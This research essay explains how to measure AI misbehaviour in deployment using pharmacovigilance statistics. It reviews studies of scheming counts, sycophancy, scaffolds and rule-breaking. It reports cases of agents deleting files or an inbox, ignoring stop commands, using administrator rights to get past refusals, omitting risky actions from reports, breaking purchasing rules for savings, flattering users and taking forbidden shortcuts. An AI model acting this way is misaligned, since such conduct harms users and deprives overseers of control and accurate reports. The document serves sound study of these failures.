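Drug regulators have worked with reports of this kind for decades. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients and health professionals tell the medicines regulator about suspected side effects. They don't have to prove that the drug caused the symptom, and many people who have side effects never report them. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without side effects. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) cite the scheme to defend studying AI misbehaviour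 through unverified user reports. They consider such reports valuable in aggregate, even though nobody can vouch for each one.

Since the number of users is missing, regulators compare reports with other reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, or ROR. For a given drug and a given side effect, it is

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d),

where a is the number of reports on the drug that mention the side effect, b is the number of other reports on the drug, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means that the side effect is no more prominent among reports on this drug than among reports on the rest.

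The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose a database has 200 reports on one model, 40 of them about deception, and 900 reports on all other models, 60 of them about deception.

| | Deception | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other models | 60 | 840 | 900 |

The ratio is (40/160) / (60/840) = 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 5.4. In drug safety, an interval entirely above 1 is a common reason to investigate further.

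Unlike a raw count, the ratio is unaffected by the model's popularity or its users' general willingness to complain. If either were ten times as high, the 40 and the 160 would both grow tenfold and the ratio would stay at 3.5. The ratio fails when something increases reports of one problem with one product. Suppose that 30 of the 40 deception reports came from the developer's own system card. Without them, the ratio is (10/160) / (60/840), or about 0.9, and the signal disappears. The confidence interval does not account for this, because it allows only for chance.

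But removing only the deception reports may overcorrect. If the same system card had also supplied 60 of the 160 reports on other problems, removing all of its reports would give a ratio of (10/100) / (60/840) = 1.4. An analyst should therefore remove every report that came from the system card, whatever problem it describes, and remove other developers' disclosures as well.

Even with perfect reporting, the ratio would not measure how often a model deceives people. Suppose the developer cut the number of other problems from 160 to 80, for instance by blocking destructive commands. The ratio would rise from 3.5 to 7, although the model was no more deceptive and the product was safer.

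Regulators therefore use these signals to choose what to investigate. They read the individual reports to see, for example, whether the symptom began after the patient started the drug and ended when the patient stopped taking it. If they still suspect the drug, they can turn to studies in which the number of patients is known. Because an unknown share of side effects goes unreported, they do not estimate the rate of side effects by dividing the number of reports by the number of prescriptions.

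For the invented model, a sensible next step would be to obtain the transcripts behind the ten independent reports and run the model in similar situations. METR wants companies to do something similar with known incidents. It has asked them to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outside researchers would lead or review the investigations, and would be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

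### Counting misbehaviour in public posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected reports from users rather than from the news. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted posts with transcripts because a transcript shows the interaction itself, not just someone's opinion of it.

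The search returned 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence for "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. A score of 5 required clear evidence, with a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one. The researchers merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which left 698 incidents. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase.

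The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to reveal rare errors, which matter because only 0.5% of the posts qualify. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave one irrelevant post in 400 a 5, the lowest score that counted, about half of the 895 incidents would be false. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5.

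The study most convincingly shows that certain behaviours occur outside laboratories. In its highest-scoring case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which had not been designed to provoke such a response.

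Inferring a trend from the count is much harder. The count rose 4.9-fold, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues considered whether people were simply talking about AI more. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI cannot explain the 4.9-fold rise. But the researchers acknowledge that wider use of agents or a change in reporting could explain it, and that their method cannot count the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

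Wider use is a strong candidate explanation for the increase in incidents. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in a podcast episode (*AI Reality Check*, 2026) that the study mostly reflected home-made agents built with OpenClaw, a free scaffold, and run with few safeguards. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, so the study's first month can include few or no incidents involving it. Even if a model's propensities hadn't changed, it would have caused more incidents once thousands of people had connected it to their email. The incidents still happened, and developers still need to know how their models behave in home-made scaffolds.

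Publicity may also have increased the number of reports. In drug safety, news coverage of a side effect often prompts patients and doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. A machine-written Summify summary of Newport's episode links a spike in the study's chart around February 22–24 to a viral post by Meta's director of AI alignment and safety, whose OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox and would not stop when she told it to from her phone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged repeated accounts of the same event and individually checked 14 viral incidents, so retellings of her story should not have inflated the total much. But merging would not remove new reports from people who read her post and decided to share what their own agents had done. Such a post may also teach people to include screenshots, which would increase high-scoring posts more than general discussion,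 and the study's comparison with other posts would not reveal this.

Later figures look more like a series of surges than a steady climb. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a second-hand account, reports that the Centre counted 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. That is slightly below the 319 incidents in the month to March 12, though the two totals are comparable only if the method did not change. The count alone cannot show whether models behaved better in the spring or people posted less about them.

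Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that limited capability could explain the more severe harms, including deleted databases, better than scheming does. However, they repeat the Financial Times' account of the AWS interruption without mentioning that Amazon disputes it. A collection of incidents can therefore present a disputed story as an example of misaligned action, and readers may never learn of the dispute.

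### Setting reports against use

Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply the missing exposure figures for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicide or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures on these conversations with estimates of how many people used chatbots, and assumed that other companies' products were similar. They estimated that the number of bad responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, because the number of relevant conversations grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million.

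Those estimates are rough. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors, they found a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. The incident database would have been far more misleading. Its matching entries implied 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two 2025 entries, which were stories about large numbers of people or chatbots.

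In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare growth in AI incidents with growth in AI use. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports of banned accounts and removed content. Their use index combines numbers of users and messages, computation, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This rate still fell when they left out any single data source.

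At that rate, general AI use would have grown only about 1.6-fold over the four months in which Shaffer Shane and colleagues' count rose 4.9-fold, so growth in general use is too slow to explain their result. Growth in the use of agents with wide permissions might explain it, but the index does not measure that separately.

The 80% fall is also weaker evidence of safer models than it appears. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy, which would lower the ratio even if the models stayed the same. The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of contributors and human editors, whose working hours did not grow 19-fold as AI use did. The report's only comparison that takes both numbers from one company avoids these two problems. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages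 to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12% in a year. The combined index fell by more than 50% per year on average. But moderation figures mostly reflect what users tried to do with the model, and they rise when a company gets better at detecting those attempts.

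## Before-and-after comparisons in live use

A count of incidents can rise because models have changed, because people use them more, or because people report more. A company that runs an agent can often separate these explanations, because it knows when it changed the model and can compare harm with and without the change while users, tools and permissions stay roughly the same. Anything else that changed at the same time can weaken the evidence that the model caused the difference.

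### Comparing users at the same time

The cleanest comparison is an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to the old model or the new one. Randomisation removes confounding, but the comparison is valid only if one user's version does not affect another user's results. That condition could fail in an office where one person's agent writes faulty code and a colleague's agent later runs it.

Detecting a change in how often a rare harm happens takes a large test. If the old model causes harm in 6 of every 10,000 sessions and the new one in 9, a test needs about 130,000 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few thousand sessions might be enough to show whether people like the new model, but they are too few to show whether it deletes files more often.

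Companies also release new versions in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The users still waiting serve as a comparison group, on the assumption that early and late recipients would have had the same rate of harm without the new version. That assumption is sound if the early users are chosen at random but doubtful if they volunteer, because people who like to try new versions may also give their agents more freedom.

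### Comparing the same product over time

If everyone switches at once, the company can measure harm every week for months before and after the switch and check whether the later figures differ from the earlier trend. This design, called an interrupted time series, assumes that the trend would have continued without the switch.

Anthropic used this kind of comparison to study how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. That is reasonable, but if users took weeks to switch to each new model, a jump would have been hard to see.

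Ordinary fluctuation in misbehaviour rates can hide the effect of a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI updated the system prompt during this period, which may explain some of the variation.

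A second product can help show what would have happened without the model change. In this invented example, one product changed its model and the other did not.

| Harms per 10,000 sessions | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with a new model | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Product with the same model | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Anyone who looked only at the first product would blame the new model for 3 extra harms. But harm rose by 2 in the other product as well, perhaps because users of both had started giving their agents harder work. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one rise from the other:

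(9 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 1

The estimated effect of the new model is therefore 1 extra harm per 10,000 sessions. This assumes that harm would have risen by the same amount in both products without the new model. An analyst can look for support by checking whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. The assumption would fail if the first product had also gained a full-access mode in the same week.

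The estimate depends on whether "moved together" means by the same amount or by the same percentage. Harm in the second product rose by 40%. If harm in the first would also have risen by 40% without the new model, from 6 to 8.4, the new model added only 0.6. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. Even with a million sessions behind each of the four rates, the 95% interval around the estimate of 1 runs from about 0 to 2.

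### Using harmed users as their own comparison

For faults that come and go, researchers can use the case-crossover design, which needs only the harmful cases. Epidemiologists devised it to study what triggers sudden events such as heart attacks. They compare what each patient was doing just before the event with what the same patient was doing at an earlier time.

Suppose a service switches users back and forth between two versions of a model, and 60 users lose files. For each loss, an investigator checks which version the user had at the time and which they had a week earlier. In 24 cases the user had the new version at the time and the old one a week earlier. In 12 cases it was the other way round. The remaining 24 users had the same version both times, so their cases can't be used to estimate the difference between versions. The estimated risk ratio is 24/12 = 2, with a 95% interval from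 about 1 to 4.

The method compares each user with themselves at two times, so anything that stays constant about a user, such as skill or a habit of granting full permissions, cancels out. It assumes that, if the version made no difference to harm, users would have been equally likely to have the new version at the time of the harm as at the earlier time. A permanent switch to the new version violates this assumption. Most users would have had the old version at the earlier time, so the new one would appear to cause harm even if it were harmless.

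Analysts can also check for bias with a negative control, such as an outcome the change could not have affected. If reports of deleted files rise by half after a new model comes out, analysts can look at complaints about billing, which the model has nothing to do with. If those also rise by half, users have probably become more willing to complain. The check assumes that the same biases affect both kinds of report. A news story about deleted files might break that assumption by prompting people to report deletions but not billing errors.

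### Giving two models the same conversations

OpenAI has another way to stop changes in use from distorting a comparison. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted misbehaviour in the replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.5 by having both continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5. Sexual content that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unacceptable responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other change was statistically significant. OpenAI's significance threshold was lenient enough that chance alone could make up to one comparison in ten look significant, so neither change is certain.

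The method works less well when models use tools, because a simulation may not recreate the files and websites that a live model would encounter. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking" 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, not to changes in what users asked. Both comparisons used ChatGPT conversations and regenerated one reply at a time, so they measured a model's propensities in chat, not how often agents cause harm.

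### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

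Tests before the release had mostly looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

An A/B test can detect only differences in what it measures. OpenAI's tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. These ratings tend to favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please its raters was likely to do well in the test.

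The release and rollback together are good evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, and neither they nor their reasons for using ChatGPT can have changed much over one weekend. Any other explanation would need a cause that began with the release and ended with the rollback. The rollback could provide a further check because it reached free users some hours before paying users. Since the two groups differ in other ways, an analyst would compare how much sycophancy fell in each group rather than its level.

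This evidence concerns the whole update, which combined several training changes. OpenAI also changed the system prompt before it restored the old model, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the system prompt after the rollback differed from the one used with the update, and that this could explain the flattery. OpenAI's fix on Sunday night might account for the difference between the prompts.

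Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The comparison supports part of this claim, because the update made the model more flattering, which OpenAI's published rules discourage. Live use therefore did reveal something about the model's propensities, but a rise in flattery does not show that the model had flattery as a goal.

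A before-and-after comparison also does not show what caused any one user's harm, just as studies of Lipitor could not show whether the drug had caused one woman's diabetes. To judge a particular case, an investigator would first have to find out which version the person had used, since the release and the rollback both took time. The investigator would then have to work out what the old version would have written and whether the person would have acted differently.

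### Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025 a growing number of users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers, and some said the models themselves had been weakened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

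| Bug | Began | What happened | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Word selection | Late August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | September 4 to 12 |

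The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

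Small shares like these are hard to detect in an average. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gave a bad answer to 10% of requests, and to 20% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise only to 10.08%, and Anthropic would need more than two million requests both before and after the change to detect the difference reliably. With 16% misrouted, the rate would be 11.6%. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 200 requests from each.

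Engineers did not know to make that comparison. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and the word-selection bug could spoil an answer but not recur when someone repeated the request. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

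A case-crossover study would have suited the routing bug, because many users' messages went to both kinds of server. The investigator would have had to choose comparison times on the same side of August 29, because misrouting was much more common after that date. Google's cloud service offered another comparison, because it ran the same model but misrouted fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

### When the scaffold changes

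Similar complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had a different source. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
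- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short. It removed the line on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic found no problems in the service that gives developers the same models without Claude Code. This suggests that the scaffold was at fault, since a weakened model would have affected that service too. The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

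The second change could easily have been mistaken for a fault in the model. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users saw it forget things and make odd tool choices. In the online shop, a bug like this could have removed the passage in which the model noticed the odd address.

Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes them to several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. More sessions were running out of space and continuing from a summary, which lowered performance in tests. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools, so part of the change was in how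 people used Codex.

The investigation did find one risky behavior in the model. When it failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, so the file could be lost if the model was interrupted before it finished. OpenAI planned to train this behavior out of future models and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits.

Users could not check what the companies reported. Anthropic published the dates of its changes but no weekly counts of failures or complaints, so outsiders could not tell whether either fell after each fix. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code customers had cancelled their subscriptions, some felt "gaslit", and one did not trust Anthropic to have found every problem.

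### What outsiders lack

To make such comparisons, an outside researcher would need to know the model version, scaffold version and permissions in each harmful session, and the total number of sessions of each kind. Public reports rarely include all of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 97 concern Claude Code, 61 concern Codex and 37 concern the coding tool Cursor. Readers cannot use these numbers to rank the products without knowing how many sessions each product had.

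Permissions matter just as much. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI described the deletions as extremely rare, and cites "a handful" of cases but no number of sessions. The rate among sessions with full access could be far higher than the overall rate.

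Even with those numbers, a comparison with GPT-5.5 would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of a change in instructions. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to avoid overwriting data, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. The model may still have contributed, because in OpenAI's tests before release, GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond what users intended but did so more often than GPT-5.5.

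Some researchers have begun to measure exposure. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified each call from its context and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

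The 0.8% figure could also make agents seem safer than they are, because a session can contain many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a session of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Anthropic cannot check this for its customers' agents, because it has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions.

The kinds of actions agents take are also changing quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein estimated use from downloads because there was no record of how often agents called each tool. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. If only those tools could do damage and the risk per use stayed the same, harm per tool use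 would have grown 2.4-fold without any change in the models.

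## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change its surroundings

When a company switches to a new model, it often changes the instructions, the scaffold or the permissions at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused any change in harm. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running the same model many times and changing only one thing in its surroundings. If harmful behaviour then becomes more or less common, a difference between models can't be the reason.

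### An error in the environment

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address. They arranged for errors to occur but did not try to trick the agents. In some runs the file was missing or the agent lacked permission to read it. In others the server could not find the web page and returned a "404" error. The researchers used seven kinds of error, nine models and five scaffolds, though most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.

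In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did or planned at least one thing that the researchers rated medium or high risk. Some agents searched unrelated files, others used administrator rights to get past a refusal, and others prepared emails to strangers. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. In 406 successful runs of the same kinds of task without an error, the researchers found only one behaviour of this severity.

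That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it leaves out error-free runs in which the agent failed, and a failing agent may be more likely to misbehave. The design called for 528 error-free runs with GPT-5. If the 406 came from those, and the agent had misbehaved in every run left out, the share of runs with misbehavior would still have been only 23%, so the errors made a large difference.

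The 64.9% includes plans that the agents never carried out and advice to users to weaken their own security, so it is not a rate of harm. It also applies only to sessions that run into an error. With the same models and scaffolds, about 1.3% of all sessions would include such behaviour if one session in 50 ran into an error, and about 13% would if one in five did.

The scaffold affected which risky behaviours GPT-5 showed. Jha and colleagues ran the model in four scaffolds, 120 times in each, on tasks where the web page was missing. The table counts the behaviours they rated as medium or high risk.

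| Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL Generalist | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Contacting strangers, or preparing to | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Weakening the security of a connection | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Someone who tested GPT-5 in only one scaffold might conclude that it makes things up, if the scaffold was Codex, or that it bothers strangers, if it was HAL Generalist. The scaffolds differ in their prompts and tools, and the experiment doesn't show which differences mattered.

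In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers changed only one scaffold setting, switching on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal. The number of risky behaviours in 40 runs rose from 39 to 52.

The model also made a difference. Across four generations of OpenAI models, five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became steadily more common as capability increased. These were the ones that take some skill, such as getting around a website's access limits.

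### One more sentence in the prompt

Even a small change in the instructions can have a large effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt included a new regulation that required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 for an order of toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time.

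The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4 31B. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late pickups led to more late pickups, because parents saw the fine as a price.

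The models had rarely overlooked the rule. They broke it more than 6,000 times across all the experiments, and their stated reasoning mentioned it in 96% of those cases. The main limitation is that the models only recommended a vendor in a simulated chat, and a model that could place real orders might behave differently.

### Teams of agents

A model can also behave differently when it works with copies of itself. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked each of five Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, with the same model in every role. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

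The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The test set contained 28 patients with sepsis, so with Mythos Preview a team missed 16 or 17 more cases than a single agent.

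The gaps were quite different on a second task, building a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's results when working alone nor its gap on the sepsis task would have predicted how safely its team built the recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer was assigned one piece of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

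This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers used a language model to label the behaviours and told it how each program had performed, which may have influenced the labels. On the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The evidence from changing the team is stronger because it doesn't depend on those labels. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. When the manager wrote a safety specification and made one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, sepsis results returned to the single-agent level. The researchers tested only Claude models, and a goal designed to conflict with safety may produce larger gaps than ordinary work would.

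### Why averages can hide the effect of a scaffold

The average effect of a scaffold across several models is often small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models to questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

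But one scaffold had large and opposite effects on two models. It split each question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model and combined the answers. On the flattery questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average of those changes is an increase of 1 point, which is far from the change in either model.

The scaffold had this effect partly because it changed the test. Splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options, so most copies of the model answered open-ended questions. Gringras cautions that this kind of difference reflects how safety is measured as well as how the model behaves. The questions also measured what the models said, not what they did with tools.

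In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) measured the actions of four mid-sized models playing customer-service agents at a simulated bank. Each model was tested in five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 conversations. In one scaffold the model had the bank's full rulebook in its prompt, and in another it had to search for the rules. A third added a second copy of the model as a reviewer that could block actions.

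Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly in the scaffold with the reviewer, the best result of the four models. When it had to search for the rules, its score fell to 82.1%, the worst of the four. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash scored between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five scaffolds. A bank that wanted the most compliant model would therefore have to choose a scaffold first. However, a test of whether scaffolds affected the four models differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the changes in ranking could be partly chance.

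In other experiments, changing the scaffold made little difference. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take a forbidden shortcut on machine-learning tasks. When the researchers moved two models from their makers' own scaffolds to a shared one, the rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither change was statistically significant. According to Huyut, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 716 tasks for coding agents, found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three scaffolds.

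These results may be mixed because a scaffold matters most when it changes what the model can see or who checks its work. Removing the options from a question or the rules from a prompt does this, while replacing one general coding scaffold with another may not.

### Scaffolds and capability scores

Capability scores also depend on the scaffold, as GPT-3.5's results on short programming problems showed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in several scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Each model's scores differ by 34 percentage points between the scaffolds, more than the 22-point gap between the two models in either scaffold.

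Changing the scaffold has less effect on some benchmarks than it did on the leaderboard. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports that average scores differed by 27.2 points between models, while no scaffold changed the average by more than 0.7 points. The largest difference a scaffold made to any one model's score was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

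In a small test, chance differences can also look like an effect of the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the researchers changed the scaffold, a difference of only four tasks out of 15. When they repeated a test of Claude Sonnet without changing anything, its score rose by two tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far rankings of models depend on the scaffold. They define the reliability of a ranking as

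reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)),

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T measures how much the differences between models vary from task to task, S measures how much they vary from scaffold to scaffold, and R is everything left over. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models.

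As the number of tasks grows, T/t and R/(t × s) shrink towards zero, but S/s stays the same. If M and S are equal and the test uses one scaffold, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Adding a second scaffold would raise the limit to 0.67.

Hardy and colleagues estimated from 30,859 agent runs that benchmarks rank combinations of model and scaffold very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but models alone less reliably (0.148 to 0.841). Records of harm in deployment have the same problem if each company's model runs mainly in that company's own scaffold. More sessions would give a better estimate of how often each combination causes harm, but would not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

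### Finding the cause in a log

Investigators of a real incident usually start with the log of a single run. A 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, cited by Srinivasan and colleagues, divides the failures of multi-agent systems into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the finished task. "Misalignment" here refers to how the agents work together, not to whether a model knowingly acted against its users' intentions. Whoever set up the system may be at fault for design flaws and missing checks, whichever model they used.

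Automated methods are still poor at finding the step that caused a failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared their system, AgentScope, with two older methods. One gives a language model the whole log at once, and the other goes through the log step by step. AgentScope converts the log into a structured record, checks it for ten kinds of failure, and selects the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

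The researchers used two sets of logs. Who&When is a public collection of 184 logs in which people had marked the faulty step. For the 303 logs in AgentErrata, the researchers took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail. The table shows how often each method found the exact faulty step using DeepSeek-V3.2, the model with which AgentScope did best.

| Method | Who&When, automatically built agents | Who&When, hand-built agents | AgentErrata |
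|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 27.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Step by step | 34.1% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| AgentScope | 36.5% | 25.9% | 35.0% |

Even AgentScope was wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. Its clearest advantage was on AgentErrata, which AgentScope's developers built around the same ten kinds of failure that AgentScope checks for. On the 126 logs from automatically built agents, it found only three more faulty steps than the step-by-step method.

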